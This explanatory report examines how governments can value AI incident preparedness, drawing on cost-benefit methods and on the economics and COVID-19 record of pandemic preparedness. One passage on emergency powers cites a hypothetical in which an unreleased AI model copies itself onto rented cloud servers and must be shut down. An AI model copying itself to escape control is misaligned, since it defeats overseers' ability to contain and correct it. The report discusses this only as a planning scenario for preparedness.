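# Valuing AI incident preparedness when the crises it guards against are rare

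## What is AI incident preparedness, and why is its value hard to measure?

AI incident preparedness is the capacity a government pays for before a crisis to detect, contain or recover from an AI incident. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm. For example, criminals might use a stolen model to attack hospital networks, or an AI agent might shut down part of a power grid by mistake. Governments have begun to hire response teams, test AI models themselves and draft emergency legal powers. The worst events this spending guards against have rarely or never happened, so nobody can look up how often they occur or what they cost. Public health officials had the same difficulty with pandemics. Economists developed ways to value pandemic preparedness, and after COVID-19 they could compare their estimates with a real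 event.

Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether they include near misses. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (OECD, 2024) reserves "incident" for actual harm and calls potential dangers "AI hazards". The harms it lists, as reprinted by the website beSpacific, are injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights and other legal protections, and damage to property, communities or the environment. A definition that includes near misses is more useful for preparedness, because a response team has to respond to them too and cannot know at the time that no harm will result. The OECD definition also sets no minimum severity, so a count based on it includes many events that no emergency team would handle.

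Preparedness limits the harm from an AI incident once it has started, while prevention makes an incident less likely. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies a safety-engineering method to AI, treats readiness for a serious incident as a separate aim from lowering the chance of one, but usage varies. *AI Emergency Preparedness*, by Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), counts efforts to prevent emergencies as part of preparing for them. Chinese emergency law puts "prevention and preparedness" together in the first of its four phases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The distinction is useful in a cost-benefit analysis because prevention changes the probability of a loss and preparedness changes its size. Preparedness will probably still be needed however much is spent on prevention, because the most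 advanced AI should be expected to cause some incidents even with safeguards in place, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

### What governments buy

Response capacity consists of people, plans and rehearsed routines. The criteria in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) include an emergency plan that covers AI, arrangements for agencies to work together, exercises with AI scenarios, and reviews after an incident. A simple example is the telephone hotline that Wasil and colleagues propose, staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency. It would help in a scenario they describe, in which employees of an AI company fear that a new system threatens national security but do not know whom in government to contact. A duty to report incidents does not alone supply this capacity. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on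 AI governance, points out that California, New York and the EU now require incident reports, but the United States has no federal plan for what happens when a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

Evaluation capacity is a government's own staff, computing power and access for testing what AI models can do and how they behave. An AI safety institute uses this capacity when it tests a model before release to find out whether it would help someone build a biological weapon. Such testing can contribute to prevention, if the company holds the model back because of the result, and to preparedness, if health officials use the result to decide which threat to plan for. Counting the full benefit under both headings would count it twice.

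Emergency powers give officials legal authority, unavailable in normal times, to order urgent action in a crisis, such as suspending an AI service. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. To stop it, officials would need access to the companies that rent out the computers and the authority to order a shutdown. A law granting these powers costs little until someone uses it. The expense then falls largely on the businesses and people who depend on the suspended service, even if the threat turns out not to be real or serious.

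### Putting a money value on it

The starting point is the expected annual loss, which is the yearly probability of each possible crisis times its cost, added up:

expected annual loss = (p₁ × L₁) + (p₂ × L₂) + …

Here p is a probability and L is a loss. Officials routinely do this calculation for building projects. *greenbook*, the manual for a software package for British public appraisals (Coverdale, 2026), gives an example with a 30% chance of a planning delay costing £2 million, a 50% chance of a £5 million overrun and a 20% chance of low demand costing £10 million. The expected loss is £0.6 million plus £2.5 million plus £2 million, or £5.1 million. Anyone who has managed a few dozen projects can estimate probabilities like these.

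Avoided loss is the difference that a programme makes to that total:

avoided loss = expected annual loss without the programme − expected annual loss with it

Pure preparedness does not change the probability of a crisis, p. If a programme reduces the loss from a crisis, L, by a share s, the expected loss it avoids is p × s × L.

Many crises would kill people, and the accounts have to enter those deaths somehow. They use the value of a statistical life, a sum for a reduction in risk that would be expected to save one life:

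value of a statistical life = what a person would pay for a small cut in the risk of death ÷ the size of that cut

Suppose 100,000 people would each pay £21.53 to lower their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay £2.153 million, and on average this would prevent one death among them. That total is the British figure for 2024, which Coverdale credits to the Department for Transport. It values small reductions in risk spread over many people and does not measure what anyone should pay to rescue a particular person. At that rate, a loss of £50 billion is equivalent to about 23,000 deaths with no other damage.

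Discounting converts future sums into today's terms, with r as the yearly discount rate:

present value = expected net benefit in year t ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

In the autumn of 2026 the British government lowered its standard discount rate from 3.5% to 3% after a review by two economists, the University of York (2026) reported. At the new rate, £100 million of benefit ten years away counts as £74 million now. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) had also proposed a special rate of 1.5% for what they call social insurance, meaning projects that bring the most benefit when the whole of society is in trouble, and gave pandemic preparedness as an example. They reasoned that a pound does more good for people who have just become poorer, so protection that arrives in a slump deserves extra weight. At 1.5%, the same £100 million would count as £86 million. The government does not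 seem to have adopted this proposal. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, but under the new guidance, as Coverdale quotes it, officials "should not use different discount rates for different types of proposals".

The benefit-cost ratio puts these pieces together:

benefit-cost ratio = present value of benefits ÷ present value of costs

A benefit-cost ratio above 1 means that the programme is expected to return more than it costs, but the ratio leaves out some benefits because they are never given a monetary value. In *Green Book Review 2025 one year on*, HM Treasury committed to making clear that a ratio below 1 does not automatically mean poor value for money, and that its guidance does not endorse any arbitrary pass mark.

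Suppose a programme costs £100 million a year and would cut the loss from a severe AI incident by 10%. If the incident would otherwise cost £50 billion, the programme would save £5 billion. These figures are hypothetical and chosen for easy arithmetic. If the yearly probability of the incident is 1%, the expected benefit is £50 million a year, and the ratio of benefit to cost is 0.5. If the probability is 4%, the expected benefit is £200 million and the ratio is 2. The programme breaks even at a probability of 2%. A reasonable official could believe either 1% or 4%, and nobody could prove either estimate wrong.

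The other inputs either matter less than the probability or are no more certain. The discount rate doesn't affect the ratio, because the annual cost and the annual expected benefit both stay constant from year to year. Even if the benefit arrived ten years after the spending, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 1.5% would raise the benefit's value by only about 16%, whereas raising the probability from 1% to 4% quadruples it. The 10% reduction in losses is also a guess. If the programme cut the loss by 2.5% instead, the ratio at a 4% probability would fall back to 0.5.

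### Why nobody can check the sum

Insurers price fire cover using records of many thousands of fires. No such record exists for £50 billion AI incidents, and waiting for one to build up helps little. If the yearly probability of such an incident is 1%, the chance of ten years without one is about 90%. If it is 4%, the chance is still about 66%. A decade without an incident is therefore only weak evidence for the lower figure. Even if the probability stayed constant, it would take almost a century without an incident for the record to favour 1% over 4% by twenty to one.

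Records of smaller incidents are easier to collect, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists estimating risks for insurance among their uses. They help less if AI risk is fat-tailed, meaning that rare, extreme events make up much or most of the expected loss, because minor failures may then reveal very little about extreme ones. Mengesha and colleagues note that experts disagree by orders of magnitude about how soon advanced AI will arrive. This is deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. Official methods handle it badly. The same researchers report that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away, or that assessors think less likely than once in 100,000 years, so a risk can be excluded however large the loss might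 be.

Even a real incident would not settle the programme's value, because no one would see what would have happened without it. If an incident costs £45 billion while the programme is running, supporters will say it would otherwise have cost £50 billion, and critics will say the programme made no difference. The costs of incidents can easily differ by far more than 10%, so comparing this incident with others would not reveal a saving of that size. Nor can a government rerun the crisis without the programme or randomly assign a response team to half of its citizens. Assessors can observe whether the plan exists and the exercise took place. Exercises provide some evidence, since a team that takes two days to find the right telephone number in a drill will probably not do better in a crisis. But they measure speed and coordination, so someone still has to guess how much damage, in pounds, each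 hour saved would prevent.

Then there is the preparedness paradox: when preparation works, the harm is small, and people conclude that the danger was small too and the preparation a waste. The usual illustration is the Year 2000 problem. Programmers spent years repairing software that stored only the last two digits of the year, little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people afterwards called the effort an overreaction. Had health officials caught a new virus in its first village, they would have had the same trouble proving what they had stopped. (During COVID-19 some people called this the "prevention paradox", but in epidemiology that term has an older meaning: most cases of a disease can come from the many people at low risk of it.)

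For AI, the paradox would take a slightly different form depending on whether the government had paid for prevention or preparedness. Successful prevention means no incident occurs, while successful preparedness keeps an incident small. If a response team found a stolen model within hours and had it switched off, the public would see only a minor outage and the high cost of the team.

The paradox is easy to misuse. Even if the chance of a severe incident were 4% a year, an average of 96 years in 100 would pass without one whether or not the response team existed. An agency that takes credit for a quiet year therefore has no better evidence than a critic who calls the year proof of waste. The paradox explains why success may go unnoticed, but it gives no reason to think that any particular programme has succeeded, because an ineffective programme would see the same quiet years.

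### Why compare AI incidents with pandemics?

Pandemics resemble severe AI incidents in ways that make preparation hard to value. They are rare and very costly, they cross borders, and early action can matter a lot because the harm spreads. The capacity needed to respond, such as laboratories and trained staff, takes years to build and sits partly idle between pandemics. Wasil and colleagues already draw on pandemic preparedness, along with counter-terrorism and cybersecurity, as a field in which experts prepare without knowing what form the threat will take or when it will come. Pandemics are also useful for studying value for money because economists put figures on preparation before COVID-19 and could then check them against what happened.

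A country can correctly identify the kind of disaster it faces and still spend money preparing for the wrong version of it. An influenza pandemic topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Mengesha and colleagues write that the preparations did not allow for infection spread by people without symptoms, which was characteristic of COVID-19.

The analogy between AI incidents and pandemics is weakest when estimating probability. Influenza alone caused pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, so modellers have at least a short record from which to estimate a yearly risk, and the biology of pandemics changes slowly. AI has no comparable record. AI systems, their safeguards and the number of people using them change from year to year, and a handful of companies can raise or lower the danger through their decisions about what to release. An estimate of pandemic risk made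 today will probably still be usable in five years, while an estimate of AI risk may be out of date before the programme it was used to justify is fully staffed.

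## How was pandemic preparedness spending justified before COVID-19?

Before COVID-19, economists justified spending on pandemic preparedness by estimating the expected annual loss from the few pandemics on record and comparing it with the cost of a programme. The main estimates ranged from about US$30 billion to US$570 billion a year, while the programmes cost less than US$5 billion. However, the economists had very little evidence about how much of the loss the programmes would prevent.

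### Counting lost income

The World Bank's *People, Pathogens and Our Planet* (2012) dealt with diseases that pass from animals to people, which make up about 70% of new infectious diseases. These diseases are cheapest to stop while they are still in animals, so the Bank proposed raising human and veterinary health services in 139 low- and middle-income countries to international standards, at a cost of $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year. Most of the preventive work would be surveillance, laboratory diagnosis and control of infection on farms and at borders. This capacity prepares countries for outbreaks and also helps prevent pandemics, because officials can contain an outbreak before it becomes one.

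The World Bank assumed that a severe pandemic would occur once every 100 years, kill 71 million people and cost $3 trillion, or 4.8% of world output. It assumed that a mild one would occur every 40 years and cost $600 billion.

severe: 1% × $3 trillion = $30 billion a year

mild: 2.5% × $600 billion = $15 billion a year

When losses are measured as output, the 71 million deaths count only through the work and spending that disappear with them. Much of the loss has other causes. SARS, a coronavirus outbreak in 2003, killed fewer than 800 people but cost an estimated $40 billion or more, mainly because frightened people stopped travelling and shopping. The Bank estimated that six animal-borne outbreaks between 1997 and 2009, including SARS, cost $80 billion or more, an average of $6.7 billion a year.

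The cost of the programme was uncertain too. The Bank's staff had budgets for controlling all diseases but did not know what share would go to those that infect people. They assumed 25% in low-income countries and 15% in middle-income ones, which gave a total of $1.9 billion. A panel of experts suggested 40% and 30%, which gave $3.4 billion. The staff admitted that this share affected the total more than any other input and was the input they knew least about.

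Four years later, after Ebola had killed about 11,300 people in West Africa, the Commission on a Global Health Risk Framework for the Future, an international panel chaired by Peter Sands, made a larger request. Its report, the National Academy of Medicine's *The Neglected Dimension of Global Security* (2016), asked for $4.5 billion a year, or 65 cents per person worldwide. According to Infection Control Today's *Report Says Future Pandemics Pose Massive Risks to Human Lives*, up to $3.4 billion of this would go to health systems in poorer countries, the same sum as the World Bank's upper estimate. Another $1 billion would pay for research on medical products, and the small remainder would go to the World Health Organization (WHO) and emergency funds.

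The commission took its estimate of the danger from *Modeling the Economic Threat of Pandemics* (El Turabi and Saynisch, 2016). The twentieth century had three influenza pandemics, so El Turabi and Saynisch assumed a 3% chance of a pandemic each year. An earlier study had estimated the damage from those three at 0.7%, 3.1% and 4.8% of world output. They simulated 10,000 centuries, drawing the loss from each pandemic at random from a bell curve fitted to these three figures. Losses averaged more than $60 billion a year, with a 10% chance that a century would average more than $120 billion a year. They counted only output lost in the first year after a pandemic began.

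The average can be checked without a simulation. The mean of the three losses is 2.9% of world output, or about $2.1 trillion, and 3% of that is $64 billion. The inputs are a better explanation for why El Turabi and Saynisch's figure was higher than the World Bank's $30 billion than the one they gave, which was that their model allowed for rare extremes. The Bank's $30 billion covers only severe pandemics, and including its estimate for mild ones brings the total to $45 billion. A bell curve also represents extremes poorly. Theirs makes a loss above 12% of world output almost impossible, although the study that supplied the three damage figures had considered a pandemic that bad.

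### Adding a value for deaths

In *Pandemic risk*, a 2017 article in the WHO's *Bulletin*, Fan, Jamison and Summers argued that lost income was the smaller part of a pandemic's damage. They also counted the deaths, using the value of a statistical life. An earlier version, *The Inclusive Cost of Pandemic Influenza Risk* (2016), gives the full calculation.

They measured severity in deaths per 10,000 people. One death per 10,000 is 735,000 deaths in a world population of 7.35 billion. They called an influenza pandemic severe if it killed at least 10 in every 10,000, and moderately severe if it killed fewer.

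moderately severe: 2% a year × 2.5 deaths per 10,000 = 0.05

severe: 1.6% a year × 58 deaths per 10,000 = 0.93

total: 0.98 deaths per 10,000 × 7.35 billion people ≈ 720,000 deaths a year

Hardly any actual year would look like this. Most would have no pandemic deaths, and an average severe pandemic would kill about 43 million people.

The figures for moderately severe pandemics come from history. For severe ones history offers a single case since 1700, the pandemic of 1918, so Fan and colleagues fitted a curve to estimates from AIR Worldwide, a company that models disasters for insurers. The curve gives the yearly probability r of a pandemic that kills more than s in every 10,000 Americans:

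r(s) = 1 ÷ (1 + 5.4s)^(4/3)

If s is 4, or more than 7 million deaths worldwide, the formula gives an annual chance of 1.6%, or once in about 63 years. If s is 30, or perhaps 100 million deaths, it gives once in about 875 years. An exponential curve, which has a much thinner tail, would put the larger pandemic at once in 27 million years. Under the formula's fat-tailed curve, severe pandemics account for about 95% of all expected deaths.

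To put a dollar value on deaths, Fan and colleagues assumed that people in high-income countries would give up 1.6% of a year's income to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. Average income there was $41,000, so they would give up $656, which implies a value of about $6.6 million per statistical life. For low-income countries, they assumed 0.7% of an average income of $780, which implies about $55,000 per statistical life. After adjusting for age, they valued the expected deaths at $7 billion a year in low-income countries, $100 billion in lower-middle-income, $200 billion in upper-middle-income and $180 billion in high-income ones, or about $490 billion in all.

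They then added $80 billion a year in lost income, for a total of $570 billion, or 0.7% of world income. Counting deaths made the estimate about seven times as large as lost income alone. (The income figure contains a small error. It includes $64 billion for severe pandemics, but the stated inputs, a 1.6% chance of losing 4% of an $80 trillion world income, give $51 billion.) *Pandemic risk* gives a total of about $500 billion instead. That seems to be the value of the deaths alone, because Fan, Jamison and Summers (2018), a longer version of *Pandemic risk*, lists $490 billion for deaths and $80 billion for lost income.

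Valuing lives by income has the uncomfortable result that high-income countries would suffer 4% of the expected deaths but account for 37% of their money value. Valuing every death equally would give a very different total. Fan and colleagues tested narrower changes, such as dropping the age adjustment, which changed the result by only about 5%. They acknowledged that assumptions about the frequency and severity of pandemics mattered much more, and gave a range of 430,000 to 1 million deaths a year. They also noted that a separate modelling team had arrived at a substantially lower number.

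Fan and colleagues compared pandemics with climate change, which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change expected to cost between 0.2% and 2% of world income. Their estimate for pandemics, 0.7%, falls within that range, but it includes the value of deaths, which most climate estimates leave out. Counting only lost income, pandemics would cost 0.1%, below the range. Fan and colleagues argued that including deaths might add little to the climate figure, because warming is slow enough for people to adapt.

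| | World Bank | El Turabi and Saynisch | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a pandemic | Severe 1%, mild 2.5% | 3% | Severe 1.6%, moderately severe 2% |
| Loss per pandemic | Severe $3 trillion, mild $600 billion | About $2.1 trillion on average | Severe: about 43 million deaths and 4% of world income. Moderately severe: about 1.8 million deaths and 1% |
| What counted as a loss | Output | Output in the first year | Income and the value of deaths |
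| Expected annual loss | $30 billion (severe), $15 billion (mild) | Over $60 billion | $570 billion |
| Yearly spending proposed | $1.9–3.4 billion | $4.5 billion, by the commission | None |

### How much of the loss would the money remove?

All this work went into estimating the expected annual loss. The World Bank assumed three possible values, 20%, 50% and 100%, for the share of that loss its programme would prevent. The yearly return on the money ranged from 14% in the least favourable case to 123% in the most favourable. The Bank called 50% plausible but had no data to support it. Its staff wrote that "no rigorous scientific, testable information is available" about the effectiveness of closer work between doctors and vets, and they thought it almost impossible to arrange a proper comparison of places with and without such cooperation.

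They offered case studies instead. In Mauritania, medical and veterinary laboratories working together found that an outbreak diagnosed as yellow fever was really Rift Valley fever. In the Netherlands, poor contact between medical and veterinary services probably helped Q fever, a bacterial disease carried by goats, spread to more than 2,000 people. These cases make it plausible that cooperation speeds up diagnosis, but they don't show how many pandemics it would prevent. Even so, the Bank's summary compared the $3.4 billion cost with a benefit of $30 billion a year, which the programme could achieve only by preventing every severe pandemic.

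The lowest return, 14%, is also less reliable than it looks. It assumes that the $3.4 billion programme prevents one in five mild pandemics. The Bank estimates that mild pandemics cost $15 billion a year, so preventing a fifth of them would save $3 billion, less than the programme costs. The return is positive because the calculation uses a 3% yearly chance of a pandemic instead of 2.5% and, apparently, counts savings on smaller outbreaks.

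The commission did not estimate a share. The National Academy of Medicine report cited Nigeria as evidence that preparation works, because the country contained Ebola despite a dense population and many health problems. Fan and colleagues left estimating the effect of spending to "other efforts", though they expected the benefits to be well above the costs. Since COVID-19, researchers have built models to try to estimate this effect.

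They argued that the share of losses prevented hardly needs to be known, because even a small share would repay the cost. A programme breaks even when that share equals its annual cost divided by the expected annual loss. For the World Bank's more expensive programme and severe pandemics, the break-even share is $3.4 billion ÷ $30 billion, or 11%, so the programme pays for itself if it stops about one severe pandemic in nine. For mild pandemics, the share is 23%. The commission's $4.5 billion would need to prevent 7.5% of a $60 billion loss, but only 0.8% of the $570 billion loss that includes deaths.

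This is a good answer to doubts about the size of the danger. If the true loss were half of $570 billion, the commission's programme would still need to remove only 1.6% of it. El Turabi and Saynisch similarly wrote that in one sense the choice of figure did not matter, because every estimate from $30 billion to $120 billion was large enough to justify action.

The argument is a weaker answer to doubts about the programme. A low threshold does not show that a programme will reach it, and a laboratory with equipment but no trained staff may not reduce losses at all. The argument would also support almost any $4.5 billion programme equally well, so it cannot help a minister choose between vaccines and veterinary inspectors. It also does not show when to stop increasing spending, because a programme ten times as expensive would still need to reduce the larger loss by only 8%.

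Fan and colleagues attribute only about $40 billion of the $570 billion to moderately severe pandemics. If the new capacity cut those losses by a tenth but was overwhelmed in a severe pandemic, it would save $4 billion a year, slightly less than the commission's budget. A small reduction justifies the budget only if the capacity also works in the worst pandemics, where nobody has had much chance to test it.

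The commission also made an argument that depended less on the share. Spending too much would leave governments with better clinics and disease surveillance than the pandemic threat required, which would still help against tuberculosis and malaria, while spending too little would risk a catastrophe. This argument is persuasive for general health services, which were most of the request, but less so for a vaccine against a virus that never spreads. It also overlooks what else the money could have bought. The commission's comparisons with other budgets, such as the $2 trillion the world spends each year on its armed forces, show that pandemics received little money, but not that more would be well spent.

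### What governments did with the advice

The estimates won attention. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary who co-wrote *Pandemic risk*, spoke at the launch of the commission's report. In *Global security and pandemic risk*, he called pandemics the issue with the "highest ratio of seriousness to policy preparation" in the world. Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, made health crises a priority for the G7 summit in 2016, and Germany's chancellor, Angela Merkel, brought pandemic preparedness to the G20 in 2017.

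One result was the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which pays for vaccines against diseases such as Ebola, Lassa fever and MERS before an epidemic creates a market for them. Norway, India, charities and drug companies backed it. In *Using the lessons of economics to stop global pandemics before they start*, Summers recommended CEPI as a global insurance policy, but he overstated the danger. He wrote that a moderately severe pandemic, the kind that comes every few decades, would cut world output by 4–5%. His own paper with Fan and Jamison puts the loss at 1% for such a pandemic and 4% for a severe one.

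Governments were asked in 2012 to spend $1.9–3.4 billion a year on preparedness, and in 2016 to spend $4.5 billion a year. It is much harder to say how much they had provided by the end of 2019, because preparedness money is scattered across health, veterinary and aid budgets. In 2012 the World Bank complained that the spending data were weak and urged governments to publish them task by task.

In 2015, only a third of countries reported meeting the standards in the International Health Regulations, the global rules on detecting and controlling outbreaks. Helping poorer countries improve their health systems was the largest item in the commission's request. A 2017 review by Moon and colleagues, cited by Fan and colleagues, concluded that governments had not done enough in response to the warning from Ebola.

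## Did countries rated as well prepared do better against COVID-19?

In the raw figures, countries that assessors had rated as well prepared did no better against COVID-19 than other countries, and some early studies found that they did worse. After researchers corrected for unrecorded deaths and the age of each population, higher preparedness scores usually went with fewer deaths. Wealth and effective government, rather than preparedness, may explain much of that link. These comparisons matter because economists had little evidence before 2020 that preparedness programmes work.

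### How assessors scored preparedness

The WHO launched the Joint External Evaluation after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. A government that volunteers for an evaluation first rates itself, then a team of outside experts visits and agrees on final scores with it. More than 100 countries have taken part. The ratings cover 19 core capacities, such as laboratories and disease surveillance. *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic* (Maruta and Moyo, 2022) reports an overall score of 40% for 42 African countries. The WHO meant the evaluation to help each government find its own gaps and plan how to close them, not to compare countries.

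The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index in October 2019, about two months before the first reports of COVID-19. Researchers used public sources to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries, according to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*. The questions cover prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which includes political stability, infrastructure and government effectiveness. The average score was 40.2 out of 100, according to NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019). The United States came first with 83.5, and the United Kingdom second.

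By the end of 2020 the United States had recorded more COVID-19 deaths than any other country. NTI had already defended the American score that April. Its *Risky Business* called the pandemic a "proof point" for its main finding, that no country was fully prepared. That finding would fit almost any outcome, but researchers can test the ranking, which implies that countries with higher scores should lose fewer people.

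### The early comparisons

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) ran one of the first tests in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*. They expected countries with high scores to detect their first case sooner and to have fewer deaths per million people, which they counted up to 11 March and 1 July 2020. On a scale from −1 to 1, a successful score would have a clearly negative correlation with deaths. They found correlations of 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation, so countries with higher scores tended to have slightly more recorded deaths. The two scores agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.82, so the failure was probably not specific to one scoring method.

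The results depended heavily on a study's end date. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the main European Union countries and the UK over time. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between the index and deaths per head was 0.52. It had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths per head, as the index's designers would have expected. The early results may partly reflect where the virus arrived first, since rich countries with busy airports tend to score well.

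### The Lancet study and the finding on trust

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022, in *The Lancet*) was a much more thorough test, covering 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. It used estimates that allow for unrecorded infections and deaths, and looked separately at how many people caught the virus and how many of those infected died. It then adjusted for conditions that governments mostly cannot control. For infections, these included the season, altitude, population density and national income. For deaths among the infected, they included age, which alone explained 47% of the differences between countries, as well as body weight, smoking and air pollution.

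After these adjustments, neither the index nor the Joint External Evaluation had a meaningful link with infections or with deaths among the infected. The parts of the scores that cover detection and response had no meaningful link either. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic had low scores but also low adjusted rates of infection and death.

Countries where more people said that "most people can be trusted" had fewer infections. The link was weaker for trust in government. If trust caused the difference, raising trust in other people to at least Denmark's level in every country would have cut infections worldwide by 40%, and doing the same for trust in government would have cut them by 13%. Trust was also associated with higher vaccination rates in middle-income and high-income countries, which suggests one way it might reduce infections.

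The 40% does not estimate what any programme could achieve. Trust in other people tends to be low where inequality and corruption are high, so the survey answers may reflect much else about a country, and the study design could not show cause and effect. Bollyky and colleagues argue that governments can build trust even during a crisis. They point to Liberia's Ebola epidemic, when youth leaders, pastors and imams learned to check households for infection. This is good evidence that local messengers help, but enlisting them is a far smaller change than raising every country's trust to Denmark's level.

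### Correcting for age and missing deaths

A year later, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion for 183 countries. They started from excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times. Few countries publish COVID-19 deaths by age, so they borrowed American death rates to work out how many deaths each country's age structure would lead one to expect:

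comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ expected deaths

expected deaths = (US COVID-19 death rate in each age group × the country's population in that group), added up over all age groups

A ratio of 2 means that a country lost twice as many people as it would have at American rates. Correcting for age matters because COVID-19 mostly killed old people, and countries with high scores tend to have older populations.

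Before the age correction, the index's correlation with excess deaths was 0.11, which could easily be due to chance. After the correction, it was −0.39. When Ledesma and colleagues also adjusted for national income, a score five points higher was associated with an excess-death ratio 0.21 lower. The world average ratio was 1.79.

This result is fragile because it depends on one of three sets of excess-death estimates. It did not hold when the researchers replaced their estimates with those of the WHO or *The Economist*, though they consider their source better because the other two rely more on officially reported deaths. Their main analysis also used the 2021 edition of the index, so some high scores may reflect capacity that governments built after the pandemic began. Some of the researchers worked for NTI, which publishes the index.

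### Why the answers differ

Countries with good laboratories and death registers record more of their COVID-19 deaths, which makes them look worse. Ledesma and colleagues cite evidence that countries with weak surveillance often recorded only one death in every 50 or 100. A 2024 study, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, compared death rates before and after correcting for this, using deaths up to 300 days after each country's first case. Before correction, a 10% higher index score was associated with a recorded death rate about 3% higher. After correction for unrecorded deaths, the rate was 7% lower, and after correction for age as well, it was 10% lower. Only the last figure was close to statistical significance.

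The *Lancet* study by Bollyky and colleagues and the study by Ledesma and colleagues may disagree partly because they treated income differently. Bollyky and colleagues removed the effect of income from infections and deaths before they tested the preparedness scores. Rich countries tend to score well, so this step could also have removed some of the effect of preparedness. Ledesma and colleagues avoided this problem by putting income and the score into the same calculation, but they adjusted for far fewer other differences between countries. Unreported deaths cannot explain the disagreement, because both studies used estimates from the same institute that allow for them.

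Two studies from July 2026 suggest that wealth explains much of the pattern. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. Across all 59, higher preparedness scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. Among advanced economies alone, and among emerging economies alone, the link was weaker and in most years no longer statistically significant. This does not prove that preparedness had no effect, because splitting the countries into two smaller groups also makes a real effect harder to detect.

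Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, found that age-adjusted excess mortality was lower in richer countries, with a rank correlation of −0.69. Adjusting for age hardly changed the countries' ranking, perhaps because the countries with detailed death records are mostly rich and have similar age structures.

| | Countries and period | Outcome | Adjustments | Link between higher scores and the outcome |
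|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haider and colleagues | Worldwide, to July 2020 | Recorded deaths per million | None in the basic correlation | More deaths (0.31 and 0.37) |
| Goldschmidt | Main EU countries and UK, to July 2021 | Deaths per head | None in the basic correlation | More deaths at first (0.52), fewer later (−0.55) |
| Bollyky and colleagues | 177, to September 2021 | Infections, and deaths among the infected | Age, income, season, altitude, health and others | None |
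| Ledesma and colleagues | 183, 2020–2021 | Excess deaths | Age; income in the regression | Fewer deaths (−0.39) |
| Jang and colleagues | 59, 2020–2024 | Excess deaths as a share of expected deaths | Split by level of development | Fewer deaths in 2020–2021, but weak within each group |

The separate parts of the index are more informative than the total. Ledesma and colleagues found that government effectiveness, which a health ministry cannot buy, had the strongest correlation with the mortality ratio, at −0.60. The correlation was −0.41 for capacity in hospitals and clinics and −0.27 for emergency planning. It was only −0.12 for exercising plans and −0.03 for the emergency operations score, and neither result was statistically significant. Jang and colleagues found that early detection, which a ministry can pay to improve, mattered most in 2021, along with the risk environment.

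These studies do not show what share of losses a given amount of spending would prevent, because they compare scores rather than budgets. An official who treated the whole link between scores and deaths as a return on health spending would overestimate that return, because part of the link comes from wealth and good government. The evidence also does not show that preparedness is useless. Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*, note that earlier studies linked higher scores to fewer deaths from ordinary infectious diseases, which most health systems deal with most of the time.

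### How Britain prepared for the wrong pandemic

Comparisons between countries cannot show why a high score might fail to help. The UK came second in the 2019 index, and by June 2023 official figures counted more than 225,000 UK deaths involving COVID-19. Hallett (2024), who chaired the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, used its power to demand documents and testimony to examine the UK in *Module 1 report*.

The British government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. It assumed that half the population might fall ill and 2.5% of those people might die, which would have meant up to 837,500 deaths in 2020. Officials thought they almost certainly could not stop a new virus from spreading, so they planned to cope with the sick and the dead. Hallett writes that Britain was prepared only to carry out this strategy.

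The 2019 national risk assessment contained one scenario in which influenza caused 820,000 deaths and another in which any other new infection caused 200. Officials could trace contacts and isolate people in the smaller kind of outbreak, but only on a small scale. The specialist centres for dangerous airborne diseases normally had eight beds in total. Nobody had planned to trace and isolate people during a pandemic. COVID-19 fell between the two scenarios, and ministers largely abandoned the 2011 strategy and devised a lockdown policy during the emergency.

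Officials had rehearsed for both kinds of outbreak. In February 2016, Exercise Alice simulated an outbreak of MERS, a deadly coronavirus, with 50 confirmed cases and about 650 contacts. Participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined some 17,000 people the year before. They agreed on 12 actions, including a briefing on South Korea's experience and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and neither the briefing nor the comparison was complete when COVID-19 arrived.

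Exercise Cygnus followed in October 2016. For three days, more than 950 people from central and local government, the health service and prisons worked through a simulated influenza pandemic that would cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The scenario began in the seventh week of the pandemic, so they could not practise stopping the virus early. The report on the exercise concluded that Britain's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic and listed 22 detailed lessons.

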